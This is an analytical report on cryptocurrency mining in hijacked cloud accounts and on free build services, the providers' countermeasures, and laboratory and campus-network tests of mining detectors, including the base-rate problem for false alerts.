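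Google advises quarantining suspicious machines aggressively in test environments and requiring human approval in production. In an example from its parent company's cloud accounts, a test machine triggered a mining alert. Software had permission in advance to copy the disk and analyze the logs, engineers confirmed the cause, and the tools isolated the machine. Investigation and containment took under 60 minutes. Google Cloud says such work used to take days.

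This is the only containment time in either company's account of mining, and it comes from nearly ideal conditions. The owner of the machine also ran the cloud, the permissions were already in place, and nobody's business depended on the machine. It shows that containment within an hour is possible with people still involved. If a hijacked account ran 280 miners at $1 an hour each, a one-hour response would limit the loss after the alert to a few hundred dollars.

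Google Cloud notes that a cloud's own controls can undo even a correct shutdown. This is a particular problem with groups of instances like the ones in the AWS campaign, because they are designed to keep a set number of machines running and may start a new miner when one is deleted.

Providers do block by default in some cases. When Google finds a customer's service account key (a credential meant for programs) exposed in public, its software automatically disables the key unless the customer has chosen otherwise. This can also disrupt a working business if an essential program uses the key. But a key that anyone can read is dangerous no matter who is using it, and Google can know this without interpreting anyone's behavior, which gives it more certainty than mining alerts usually do.

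A provider could also block only the suspicious requests. The AWS intruder needed many new instances from a place where the customer did not normally work, so AWS could have held those requests until the owner confirmed them, without affecting the customer's existing machines. Some customers would have to wait on a busy day, and a hijacker who controls the owner's email could confirm the requests himself. Still, delaying an unusual order of 280 machines by an hour seems much less harmful than a wrongful shutdown, and it is surprising that AWS does not mention this option.

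### Separate quotas for separate services

Two years earlier, miners had found a way to get more computing without asking for a higher quota. Brucato (2023), in *AWS's Hidden Threat*, described an operation that his employer, the cloud security firm Sysdig, had named AMBERSQUID. The miners spread their work over several AWS services that attackers rarely use, including ones for building web applications, running containers and developing machine learning models. Because they took a moderate amount from each service, they never had to ask AWS to approve more, as they would have if they had only launched ordinary instances in bulk.

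Separate quotas on each service do not cap an account's total use. An account that can use $1,000 of computing a day in each of ten services can use $10,000 a day in total without exceeding any quota. Sysdig estimated that AMBERSQUID could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day. The November 2025 intruder exploited the same gap by using containers as well as instances, and by splitting the instances between full-price machines and discounted spare capacity, which AWS counts under a separate quota.

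AMBERSQUID shows a weakness in what triggers approval, not in the approval step itself, which the miners avoided. The trouble they took to avoid it suggests that they expected it to stop them or draw attention. A limit on the account's total spending would have covered all the services together, but only if the provider calculated the spending quickly enough. Most long-established AWS accounts still have no such limit.

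Spreading the work out also made the miners harder to remove, because the victim had to search every service for them. Security teams often overlook the less common services, according to Brucato. Candid.Technology, a technology news site, dates the start of the operation to May 2022 and reports that the attackers kept opening new accounts to distribute their software until March 2023. Sysdig published its findings in September 2023, 16 months after the start. AWS or individual victims may have caught some of the miners much earlier without announcing it, so the 16 months don't measure how long detection took. SoS-VO's *New AMBERSQUID Cryptojacking Operation Targets Uncommon AWS Services* reports that Sysdig came across the operation through its own bulk analysis.

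### What the publishers choose to count

AWS and Google see more cloud abuse than anyone else, and they decide which parts of it to publish. Google's headline figures have changed in ways that make it impossible to follow mining over time. The changes need not have a bad motive, since analysts write about what seems new, and by 2025 mining no longer did. But readers can't tell whether mining dropped out of the statistics because it became rarer or because analysts lost interest in it.

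The samples may also be much smaller than they look. Google did not publish the number of incidents behind its 2025 percentages, but in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025), every share for the first half of that year fits a total of 34. Weak or absent credentials, at 47.1 percent, would be 16 incidents, misconfiguration, at 29.4 percent, would be 10, and leaked credentials, at 2.9 percent, would be one. The shares for the second half of the year fit a total of 81. The real totals could be multiples of these. If they are not, the leaked credentials that Google called an "urgent, evolving risk" account for a single incident. Google cautions that the data may not represent all its customers.

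A company's interests can also affect how it interprets its data. The share of break-ins through software flaws rose to 44.5 percent in the second half of 2025, and Google Cloud suggests that its secure default settings may have closed the easier routes. That is possible, but a serious flaw in a popular tool for building websites also became public that December, and intruders were using it to install miners within about two days. In a sample of 81, one such flaw could account for much of the increase even if Google's defaults had not improved.

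Security firms have the opposite bias. Sysdig sells cloud monitoring, so it benefits if customers believe that the provider's standard checks let expensive attacks through. Its figure of $10,000 a day is an estimate of what the operation could cost, not a bill that a named victim received. AWS has both biases because it has a reputation to protect and also sells GuardDuty. In its account of the November campaign, it explains at some length which features customers should turn on.

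The reports are still useful. Their most believable claims are those that don't benefit the publisher or that another company could easily disprove. AWS gained nothing by revealing that an intruder had miners running in ten minutes, and it could easily have disproved Sysdig's claim about quotas. Claims without a number, such as AWS's statement that it alerted customers "quickly", deserve less weight.

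Neither AWS's account of the campaign nor Google's 2026 report gives a measured detection lag for mining, which is the figure most needed. The closest substitute is a table of Google Cloud's estimates of how long it takes to discover an incident of any kind. Google estimates that discovery is nearly immediate with strong monitoring but takes "days to months" without it, partly because the company depends on whoever owns the project to notice and report the problem. These are rough ranges, and Google gives no data on how many customers fall into each group.

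Google reports how long detection took for a few intrusions of other kinds. In 2025 an intruder stole a software developer's token, gained full control of the company's AWS environment and deleted production machines. The victim noticed three days after the first compromise. Spies who copied source code from another victim stayed undetected for at least 18 months. Detection of a miner falls somewhere between the two, because mining breaks nothing but runs up a bill, and a monthly invoice should give most customers a chance to notice within weeks. AWS could help show whether they usually do by using its own records to publish the median running time of the miners in the November campaign, without naming any customers.

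## Free accounts: measurements of mining on trial and build services

AWS and Google don't publish most of what they know about hijacked accounts. Mining on free build services is easier for outsiders to study because many of the miners left their code publicly visible.

### Why miners use build services

Build (CI) services compile and test programmers' code, so they have to run code from strangers. In its 2021 complaint *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, the build service LayerCI said users often disguised a miner as a step in building a website.

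Heavy processor use isn't enough to identify a miner either, because compiling a large program or testing a website in an automated browser can also keep a processor busy for an hour. LayerCI found one user whose miner ran inside such a browser, where it looked much like an ordinary test.

That user earned about $2.50 a month from each running miner. LayerCI estimated that the income from 60 miners would equal a full-time wage in Vietnam, where the user seemed to live. Another user made up to $77 a month by mining at four build services from a single repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. With earnings this small, a person needs many accounts, many services or both to earn much from mining.

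Mining became more tempting as cryptocurrency prices rose. LayerCI put the total value of cryptocurrencies at $190 billion in January 2020 and $2 trillion in April 2021. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*, from May 2021, lists ten services where such mining was reported, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure. An engineer at CodeShip, another of the ten, told The Record that some miners paid for accounts because the small fees were far less than AWS charged for the same computing.

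### Searching public code for miners

A miner has to tell his software which wallet should receive the coins. He usually also names a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robbery on DevOps*, a paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, used these details as search terms. They looked for wallet addresses and pool names in GitHub repositories and in the logs of build services, and found 1,974 cases of mining, which they sorted into 30 campaigns. (The paper calls the cases "instances", but they aren't virtual servers.)

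The cases involved 607 GitHub accounts, 865 repositories and 12 cryptocurrencies, of which Monero brought in the most money. The researchers estimated total revenue at over $20,000 a month. If all 30 campaigns had been running at once, they would have averaged roughly $700 a month each, though a few large ones may have taken most of the money.

The number of services the miners used is less clear. The paper's abstract gives 11 "mainstream" platforms, while a graphic on the researchers' poster gives 23 "victimized" ones. The higher number may include small services that the abstract leaves out. Neither source explains the difference, so "at least 11" is the safer figure.

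The longest mining job lasted 33 months. Build services shut down their machines after each job, so the same job must have restarted repeatedly for almost three years without the service stopping it. The search method favored such extreme cases, because when GitHub removes a miner's repository on the first day, researchers can no longer find its public code. The method also missed miners who kept their wallet addresses out of public code. The 1,974 cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably overrepresent miners that the services were slow to catch.

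In a later search, described in *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines*, the security firm Trend Micro found more than a thousand repositories set up to mine cryptocurrency on GitHub's build service in 2022. GitHub had already disabled many of the mining jobs. Trend Micro gave no start and end dates for the jobs, so how long GitHub took to detect them is also unknown.

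### PurpleUrchin

A year before it described AMBERSQUID, Sysdig found a group collecting free accounts on a much larger scale and named the operation PurpleUrchin. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku, which runs customers' web applications, and 900 at Buddy, a build service. Some press reports gave the GitHub figure as 300, which appears to be a mistake, since Morin lists only about 40 GitHub names and TechTarget also reported "more than 30".

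In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* that the PurpleUrchin group had opened more than 130,000 accounts across several services. Of these, 100,723 were at Heroku, 50 times as many as Sysdig had found there three months earlier. Unit 42 had collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data, so it probably just saw more of the operation. Outside counts like Li and colleagues' could be too low by a similar factor.

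At its peak in November 2022, the group used programs to open three to five GitHub accounts a minute. These programs passed the sign-up tests meant to block automated registration.

The peak may have been short. At four accounts a minute, or 5,760 a day, the group could have opened all of its roughly 30,000 known accounts outside Heroku in about five days. Unit 42 warns that its view was limited, so the true total may be higher and the peak may have lasted longer.

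Some of PurpleUrchin's accounts went beyond free computing and left bills unpaid, and Unit 42 concluded that the group had given services false or stolen card details. One of the largest debts Unit 42 found was only $190. Unlike Ho Jun Jia, who ran up millions under one name, PurpleUrchin spread small losses over a huge number of accounts.

Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, more than three years before the peak. As with the Ukrainian suspects, the length of the group's activity doesn't mean that any single account mined for years.

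### Why faster detection leaves some miners running

The number of accounts at work at any moment depends on how fast the miner opens them and how long each one lasts. If *r* is the number of new accounts per minute and *T* is the average lifetime of an account in minutes, the number of live accounts settles at

*N = r × T*

Take four new accounts a minute, the middle of Unit 42's range. The lifetimes in this table are invented.

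| Average lifetime (invented) | Live accounts at 4 new ones a minute | Live accounts at 0.4 new ones a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 240 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 4 | 0.4 |

If the service cuts the average lifetime from an hour to ten minutes, it prevents five-sixths of the mining. It still has 40 miners running around the clock, because a new account replaces each one it suspends. To get the average below one live account, it would have to suspend each account within 15 seconds, which is impossible for a detector that needs to monitor a program for a minute before classifying it.

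Real accounts probably lasted longer than the hypothetical ones. Morin found that PurpleUrchin used each GitHub repository within a day or two of creating it. If accounts lasted that long at the November peak, between 5,760 and 11,520 would have been live at once. Morin couldn't tell whether GitHub was removing accounts or the group was abandoning them as they reached the free limit, so these figures don't measure how fast GitHub reacted.

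A service could avoid the 15-second problem by screening code before it runs, so that miners never start. But screening works only for miners the service can recognize from their code, and it may delay or block an honest programmer's job that resembles one.

The other approach is to reduce *r*. A sign-up test that stops nine out of ten attempts cuts four new accounts a minute to 0.4, which leaves 24 running if each lasts an hour. If nothing limits the number of attempts, the miner's software can try ten times as often and get back to 240. A limit on sign-up therefore works best when each account uses up something scarce, such as a phone number or a payment card that the service won't accept twice. A miner with 50 usable cards can then open only 50 accounts in total, however fast the software works.

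Even a tiny cost for opening an account could make this kind of mining unprofitable. Morin estimated that PurpleUrchin needed several thousand free GitHub accounts to earn $137, which is a few cents per account. If each account had cost ten cents to open, the group would have lost money, while an honest programmer who needs only one would barely notice the cost. Quick detection also reduces what each account can earn, so an even smaller cost would then be enough.

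Events at Docker, a company that offered free automatic builds of packaged programs, resembled the calculation. In April 2021 build hours rose to twice their usual level, according to Docker (2021), and by the end of the month the company had deactivated about 10,000 accounts for mining. The mass suspension brought little relief, as about 2,200 new miners appeared the following week, or about one every four and a half minutes. Docker doesn't say whether the same people were behind them, so these figures don't show how long suspended miners took to return.

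### Smaller allowances, card checks and closed plans

Travis CI, a build service popular with open-source projects, was among the first to cut its free plan. In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (November 2, 2020), the company complained that miners and other abusers were tying up its queues and slowing everyone's builds. It gave open-source projects that had been building for free a one-off allowance of about 1,000 minutes. Projects that needed more could apply, and staff would decide case by case.

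A smaller allowance, like faster detection, shortens the time each account can mine but does not limit the number of accounts. Travis CI later said it was confident that its changes had brought the abuse "under control". But in 2021 it reported that miners were still using up trial credits, and from October 20 it required card details from everyone who started a new trial.

GitLab had taken that step five months earlier, on May 17, 2021, when it began requiring a card from new free users who wanted to use its build machines. It placed a temporary one-dollar hold on the card. The company wrote, "We will never fully solve platform abuse", but it aimed to make mining more difficult and expensive (GitLab 2021). In July it also began to count builds of new public projects against a monthly quota of minutes.

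By September, mining on GitLab's free plan was rising again. The staff proposal *Add Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse by storing non-identifying credit card* reports that the card check had some success, but that dedicated miners had begun to validate many accounts with one card. GitLab wasn't keeping enough information about the cards to notice. Its engineers proposed storing a few details of each card, so that finding one bad account would lead them to all the others validated with the same card. They estimated that this would take one engineer about a month.

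For four months, GitLab confirmed that each card was real but did not check whether another account had already used it. A miner could therefore pay for the first account and get the rest free by reusing the card. This mistake is fairly easy to fix, which suggests that card checks in general may work better than they did in GitLab's first attempt.

GitLab's next measure has the most encouraging figure from any of these services. On April 29, 2022, it began using software to rate the risk of each login, and about 10 percent of logins had to pass a harder puzzle. GitLab (2022) reports that the number of accounts blocked by its staff and software fell by more than 40 percent. The company plausibly took this as a drop in abuse, but the figure covers spam as well as mining, and blocked accounts would also fall if miners were getting better at avoiding detection.

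Other companies ended free services instead. Microsoft ended its free grants to open-source projects on Azure Pipelines in February 2021 and directed free users to GitHub, which it also owns and where staff were putting more work into detecting abuse. Sourcehut, a small service, also planned to end its free builds. Docker withdrew its free automatic builds on June 18, 2021, seven weeks after deactivating the 10,000 accounts.

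Heroku announced in August 2022 that it would start shutting down its free plans on November 28, citing the "extraordinary amount of effort" its staff were spending on fraud and abuse. This is plausible, since PurpleUrchin alone had opened some 100,000 accounts there, but Heroku also wanted to focus on paying customers and may have welcomed a reason to end the free plans. PurpleUrchin's surge at GitHub came in the same month that those plans ended. The group may have moved to GitHub because it was losing Heroku, but the timing is weak evidence for this, and Unit 42 doesn't make the connection.

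Closing a free plan is the only one of these measures certain to stop abuse of that plan. A company that does so also concedes that it couldn't tell miners from programmers with the resources it was willing to commit.

### What honest users lost

The programmer Jeff Geerling had connected more than 200 open-source projects to Travis CI since 2012. He wrote in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench* that on the day of the 2020 announcement he found none of his builds worked, because he had already run out of credits.

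A thousand minutes was also very little for a large project. A developer on the mailing list of EPICS, software that laboratories use to control particle accelerators and other large instruments, calculated that one build took about 190 minutes (EPICS (2020)). The new allowance would cover five builds, after which the project would have to buy more minutes or ask Travis CI's staff for an exception. An honest project with heavy tests can need more computing than a miner's throwaway account, so a cap on minutes restricts it more.

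Card checks caused a different problem for open-source projects, which rely on corrections from strangers and want to test each one before accepting it. In *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, a discussion on GitLab's forum, one user complained that outside contributors now had to verify themselves with a card before those tests would run. The user accepted the reason for the rule but had chosen GitLab before the rule existed.

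Heroku's free plan had mostly served small projects. RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022) describes its value to students, teachers and nonprofits, many of whom used it to put their first app online. The cheapest replacement for running an app cost $7 a month, and a database cost extra. Heroku promised a program for students and nonprofits, but a teacher could no longer simply tell 30 pupils to sign up.

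None of these companies published how many honest users it turned away. They counted the accounts they blocked, but a student who closes the page when asked for a card leaves no blocked account to count. Their statements therefore don't show whether the checks did more good than harm.

### Free services in 2025 and 2026

As of August 2026, GitLab's *Identity verification* requires every new user to confirm an email address, and software scores each user's risk. Medium-risk users also have to confirm a phone number, and high-risk users may need a credit card as well. GitLab won't accept a phone number or card that belongs to a banned user, which closes much of the gap its staff found in 2021.

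How easily an honest applicant can sign up still depends on where he lives. A student in Berlin who gets a medium risk score can verify by phone in about a minute, but phone checks don't work at all in 15 countries and territories, including China, Indonesia and Pakistan, and work unreliably in another 21. People there can try a credit card or write to support, so a student in Jakarta with the same score and no card needs an employee's help.

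According to GitLab's *Abuse Engineering Group*, the company still screens build jobs for mining after users gain access, using rules that its engineers have to change quickly as miners adapt. GitLab concedes in *Instance Resiliency*, last reviewed in April 2025, that most measures against abuse also get in the way of ordinary users. It keeps the details of many of these measures confidential to avoid helping miners. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well those measures work.

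Mining on free accounts continued after the cutbacks. Netlify, a company that builds and hosts websites, saw a mining campaign arrive in waves from September 2024 until about November 10. It linked more than 3,200 sign-up addresses to the campaign and found that the miner had built them from just 46 underlying addresses, or about 70 from each, though not every address necessarily led to a working account. The miner was still active even though its wallets had received only about $6,500 since July 2021, from more than three years of intermittent mining.

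Mining on free accounts continued after Ethereum, the network behind Ether, gave up mining in September 2022. LayerCI had argued in 2021 that free services would survive only if cryptocurrencies gave up mining, and had pointed to Ethereum as a hopeful example. PurpleUrchin peaked two months after Ethereum's change, and both it and Netlify's miner used minor coins suited to mining on ordinary processors.

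*DevOps Tools Under Siege* (2025) describes a campaign, discovered by the security firm Wiz, in which miners used companies' own badly configured development software. The campaign doesn't prove that miners left free accounts for company systems, because different people may be behind the two kinds of mining, and both could be growing. Someone would have to count mining on free accounts the same way for several years to show whether it has declined, and none of the services offering those accounts has published such a count.

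AWS's lighter sign-up, which usually requires no card, accepts a GitHub account. In 2022, PurpleUrchin's software was opening several GitHub accounts a minute. GitHub may well have improved its tests since then, and AWS can run its own checks. But if AWS relies on GitHub to verify that there is one real person behind each account, someone could get up to $200 of AWS computing each time they exploit a weakness in GitHub's sign-up.

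## Laboratory tests of software that detects miners

The providers' reports on hijacking and free-tier abuse don't show how often their detectors flag honest customers. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory, because they start every program themselves and know which ones are miners. They calculate the share of miners that a detector catches (its true-positive rate) and the share of legitimate workloads that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate).

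### What a detector can read

Mining software repeats one kind of calculation for hours and regularly exchanges messages with a pool. Both activities leave traces, and detectors differ in which traces they check.

Processor use is the easiest measurement to get, because a provider already records it for billing and doesn't have to enter the customer's instance. In *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates*, Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta (2014) tried to detect miners using only totals of this kind. They chose totals to protect privacy, since most intrusion detectors at the time inspected the contents of network traffic. On a cloud of three small computers, they recorded processor, disk and network activity every five seconds. Processor use combined with the number of packets sent distinguished mining best, but some mining readings still overlapped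 with those of a legitimate program doing heavy calculations.

Hardware counters, small registers in a processor that count events such as failed lookups in its fast memory, are more precise. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 kinds of event on two laptops while running miners for 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 demanding ordinary tasks, including video encoding and a computer game. Each mining algorithm repeats the same operations, so it raises some counts much more than others. Five seconds of readings were enough for nearly perfect classification. However, such detectors generally need administrator rights on the machine, as *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes. Graphics processors offer similar readings. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026),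 a stand-in for a miner drew high power at top clock speed while the chip reported no use of its computing cores.

A program makes a system call each time it requests something from the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data. Recording these calls requires installing monitoring software inside the instance, whereas network traffic passes through equipment that the provider controls. Encryption hides the contents of network messages but not their size, timing or destination.

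| Signal | Access to the customer's machine | What it can reveal about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use and other billing totals | None | How busy the machine is |
| Hardware counters | Usually administrator rights | What kind of calculation a program performs |
| System calls | Monitoring software inside the operating system | Which programs run and possibly which files they open |
| Network traffic | None, if the provider monitors its own network | Whom the machine contacts and when, plus the contents of unencrypted messages |

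The more precise signals require access to the instance, which limits where they are useful. A company can install a monitor on its own instances to protect itself against hijackers. But unless the provider builds the monitor in, a miner with his own account will leave it out, and a hijacker who orders new instances can do the same. Build services have an advantage because they run the operating system themselves.

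### CryptoGuard

*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads system calls on Linux machines. The detector works in two stages because recording every call by every program would take too much memory and computing power.

In the first stage, a monitor on each machine keeps an approximate tally of how often each type of call occurs. The tally is a table with *d* rows of *w* counters. Each row assigns every type of call to one of its counters, and several types may share one. To estimate how often call *s* occurred, the software looks up its counter in every row and takes the lowest number:

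*estimate(s) = min over rows i of C[i, hᵢ(s)]*

Here *C* is the table and *hᵢ(s)* is the counter that row *i* assigns to *s*. Sharing a counter can only raise a count, so the lowest count is the closest to the true one. The smallest table in the tests had 165 counters, and it stays that size however many programs the machine runs. A central server receives the counts, and a neural network classifies whether the machine is running a miner based on how they change over time.

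The second stage examines only the suspicious machines. Another neural network classifies each program as harmless or as one of two families of miner, based on the sequence of calls the program made in the last 30 to 90 seconds. CryptoGuard can then cut the program's connections, block some of its calls or terminate it. Before terminating a program, it checks for further evidence, such as a scheduled task that would restart a miner. Of the 123 malware samples in the test, 40 had created such tasks.

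Park and colleagues started with 139 real miner samples that the software company VMware had collected in 2021. Of these, 123 ran properly on the test system, which consisted of 50 virtual machines on one physical server. The researchers ran them alongside five common server programs, such as the web server Nginx and the database MySQL.

They report the results mainly as F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of alerts that are right, with recall *R*, the share of miners caught (another name for the true-positive rate):

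*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

The score is high only if both numbers are high. Averaged over two neural network designs, CryptoGuard scored 96.12 percent in the first stage and 92.26 percent in the second. In the second stage, one design scored 87.86 percent and the other 96.67 percent, and an operator would presumably use the better one.

The detection and false-alert rates are more informative for a provider than the scores. In the first stage, both designs caught about 95 percent of the machines with miners. One wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the clean machines and the other 3.8 percent. In the second stage, the better design caught 92 percent of one family of miners and 98 percent of the other. It wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of the harmless programs, compared with about 9 percent for the weaker design. Park and colleagues give no rate for the two stages combined, but the combination should produce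 fewer false alerts than either stage alone.

These rates come from an easy test. Of the 123 samples, 100 belong to a single malware family, Sysrv. Park and colleagues also recorded each program for 300 seconds, trained the first-stage networks on the first 168 seconds and tested them on the last 90. The networks therefore had to recognize miners they had been trained on, which is much easier than recognizing new ones. The harmless programs were few and didn't include compilers, video encoders or scientific simulations, which are more likely than a web server to resemble a miner.

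The paper's most favorable result, an overhead of 0.06 percentage points, comes from a nearly idle machine, where processor use was 0.29 percent without monitoring and 0.35 percent with it. When Park and colleagues put the five server programs under load, monitoring raised the programs' own processor use by an average of 10.97 percent. A company whose servers are already fully occupied would need roughly one extra machine for every nine it rents, which is expensive protection against an intruder it may never have.

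Detection took about 85 seconds. The November 2025 intruder first requested 280 instances in an AWS account. At $1 an hour each, that many instances would use less than $7 of computing in 85 seconds. If a detector worked this well in a real cloud, it would be fast enough, but its false alerts would be a much bigger problem than the delay.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Half of CryptoGuard's first-stage recordings came from machines with a miner. In a real cloud the share is presumably far smaller, so a larger share of alerts would be false. For illustration, suppose a provider runs a million workloads, of which 1,000 are miners, and its detector catches 96 percent of miners with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The detector would correctly flag 960 miners and wrongly flag 9,990 other workloads.

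The detector flags 960 of the 1,000 miners. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 honest workloads, or 9,990. Of 10,950 alerts in total, under 9 percent are right. In general, if a share *m* of workloads are miners, the true-positive rate is *t* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

*precision = m·t / (m·t + (1 − m)·f)*

| False-positive rate (illustrative) | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
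|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 960 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 1% | 960 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 960 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 960 | 100 | 91% |

For 90 percent of its alerts to be right, the provider can have at most about 107 false ones, a false-positive rate near 0.01 percent. If the detector with the 1 percent false-positive rate caught every miner, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 8.8 to 9.1 percent.

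Showing that a detector is this accurate takes a large test. Park and colleagues had 2,010 recordings of clean machines, so even one false alarm would be a rate of about 0.05 percent. The example also checks each workload only once, but a detector that runs all day has many more chances to flag an honest customer.

A much larger share of the same detector's alerts would be right among customers who are more likely to be miners. If 10 percent of the workloads on newly opened free accounts were miners, 91 percent of the alerts on those accounts would be right, even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A build service could reasonably suspend new accounts on that evidence, but a provider that did the same to long-standing business customers would mostly suspend innocent ones. Combining the detector with other warning signs, as GuardDuty does with its own detector, also raises the share of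 alerts that are right.

### CryptoCatch: a second check on every alert

*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reduces false alerts by testing whether a suspected mining pool really is one. The software runs where a local network meets the internet. A classifier first examines groups of ten packets, the small units in which computers send data, for their sizes and timing. If the traffic looks like mining, the software contacts the address at the other end and sends the opening request a miner would send. A pool usually replies in a recognizable format, even if it rejects the request.

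Shi and colleagues trained the classifier on similar amounts of traffic from mining seven cryptocurrencies and ordinary traffic from a public 2017 dataset. It reached an F1 score of 0.99. A related classifier identified the cryptocurrency being mined with 99.39 percent accuracy.

They then tested the system on six hours of traffic from a campus network, where only 150 of 28,074 encrypted connections, or about half a percent, were mining. On a sensitive setting, the classifier caught 132 of them but wrongly flagged 3.85 percent of the honest connections, or about 1,075, so only 11 percent of its alerts were right. These counts give an F1 score of about 0.19. The score fell from 0.99 because mining was much rarer in this traffic, which is known as the base-rate problem.

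The second check removed every false alert, leaving none among 27,924 honest connections, and kept all 132 correct alerts, which brings the F1 score back to about 0.94. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a test with no errors in *n* independent tries could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 0.01 percent. That is roughly what the provider in the example needs, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a provider's traffic is more varied than six hours of traffic on one campus.

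The method also depends on mining pools responding to unknown computers. In a separate test, 147 of 149 pool addresses responded, and the two that didn't served miners that run inside web browsers. Pool operators could become more selective about which computers get a response if many networks began checking pools this way.

CryptoCatch intrudes relatively little on privacy. It needs the addresses at both ends, the type of connection, and the size and timing of the packets, but not their contents. It can prove that a machine is mining, but not that the mining is unauthorized. Shi and colleagues note that it can't distinguish a researcher's miner from any other on their campus. This matters less to a provider that forbids mining, as Google does on its free trials, because every confirmed miner there is breaking the rules.

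### Ten months on a live network

Tekiner and colleagues complained in their 2021 survey that most detection studies did not report whether the detector worked on live or recorded data. In *MineShark* (2025), Xi, Fu and colleagues show how much this can matter. They ran a detector on all traffic between their campus and the internet from March to December 2023.

In July Xi and colleagues installed an updated model that had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on recorded data. On the live network it raised alarms on 2.2 percent of the traffic it judged, and almost all of them were presumably false, since mining was so rare. The update also tripled the number of mining addresses discovered, which was a good reason to accept the extra alarms. Two earlier detectors did far worse, each raising alarms on more than 30 percent of a sample of the campus traffic, although one of them had a false-positive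 rate of 2.5 percent in the same researchers' laboratory test.

MineShark, like CryptoCatch, checks its own alarms. It dismisses addresses that most visitors use in ways that don't look like mining, and contacts the most suspicious of the rest. These steps removed over 99.3 percent of the false alarms and left around 100 addresses a day for further checks. MineShark was more intrusive than CryptoCatch because it also searched the contents of up to 20 packets from each suspicious connection for mining terms. The university's review board approved the project, and after six weeks the researchers deleted the data they had collected for retraining.

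Over the ten months, MineShark found 105 mining pools before the campus's commercial security systems blocked them. Connections to the unencrypted pools continued for an average of five days after MineShark first detected them, and connections to the encrypted ones for 19 days. The commercial systems never detected 13 of the pools, which stayed active for a median of 26 days. But the comparison could only favor MineShark, because it left out pools that the commercial systems found first. Once a commercial system had blocked a pool, there was no traffic left for MineShark to detect.

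The five and 19 days passed because MineShark had no authority to block anything. These periods ended when a different system caught up, so they aren't containment times in the usual sense, but they show how little a correct detection achieves if nobody acts on it. The laboratory tests of CryptoGuard and CryptoCatch don't measure the response to a detection. Park and colleagues timed CryptoGuard only until it reached a verdict. A provider would still have to decide whether to trust that verdict enough to stop a customer's program, and with GuardDuty alerts, AWS normally leaves that decision to the customer.

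### Slowing jobs instead of identifying miners

Li and colleagues, who counted the mining on build services, took a different approach because they considered reliable detection too hard. Their software, Cijitter, inserts delays into running jobs without having to identify which ones are mining. The delays most affect programs that, like miners, access memory rapidly and steadily and must finish a series of short tasks on time.

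A miner can start at any hour, but each of its tasks soon expires. The pool gives it work on the next block, and any unfinished work becomes worthless when someone else completes that block. By contrast, a programmer can still use compiled software that finishes building a minute late.

In Li and colleagues' tests, delays added less than 10 percent to the running time of 94.3 percent of ordinary build jobs. The average "delay ratio" for miners was 95.3 percent, which could mean that mining took 95.3 percent longer or that delays took up 95.3 percent of the running time. A miner would get about half as much done in the first case and about a twentieth as much in the second. Li and colleagues conclude that the delays make mining unprofitable.

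Cijitter's main advantage over a detector is that its mistakes do less harm. A false alert can shut down an honest programmer's job, while a delay usually just makes it finish later. On services that ration minutes, though, delays can reduce the number of jobs a user can run. The EPICS laboratory software, for example, would get four builds instead of five out of Travis CI's allowance if each took 10 percent longer. Another 5.7 percent of ordinary jobs were delayed by 10 percent or more.

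The method works only against workloads with tight deadlines and thin margins. PurpleUrchin's free GitHub accounts earned a few cents each, so losing half of that might leave less than it cost to open an account. A hijacker with 280 instances at someone else's expense has a much wider margin and would still profit from mining at half speed. The effect is weaker still when there are no deadlines, because someone who uses stolen computing to guess passwords or render a film gets the same result a little later, when it is worth almost as much.

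### Miners that limit their activity

All these tests used miners whose operators could not react to the detector. Gangwal and colleagues explicitly assumed that operators want the highest possible profit and would not slow their miners to avoid detection, arguing that limiting the mining would make it less profitable.

A miner that limits its activity earns less per hour but not necessarily less overall. If it runs at a fifth of its full speed and survives ten times as long, it earns twice as much. It is also harder to detect, at least from processor use. When Park and colleagues slowed their miners down, a detector based on processor use went from excellent to nearly useless, while CryptoGuard's score hardly changed. They concede that more elaborate disguises might defeat CryptoGuard and leave these to future research. Xi and colleagues tested MineShark on several kinds of disguised traffic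 and caught at least 90 percent of it, but they chose the disguises themselves and don't claim that MineShark would withstand an opponent who had studied it.

A detector that only forces miners to slow down still helps the provider somewhat. Under a fixed quota, a miner that uses only part of each instance gets less from the account. The slowdown helps the victim of a hijacking less, because the victim pays full price for every new instance however little the miner uses it.

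Some intruders don't try to hide. The November 2025 intruder tried to use the whole quota at once, which makes sense for someone who expects to lose the account soon. Such miners are the easiest for these detectors to catch, but they also run up the largest bill for every hour that nobody responds to an alert.

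## What the losses add up to and who pays

A miner's income is a poor guide to the bill he leaves behind. If *C* is the price of the computing and *V* the value mined with it, the cost ratio is

*R = C / V*

In the cases with usable figures, the ratio runs from about 3 to about 750.

### Ratios from court records

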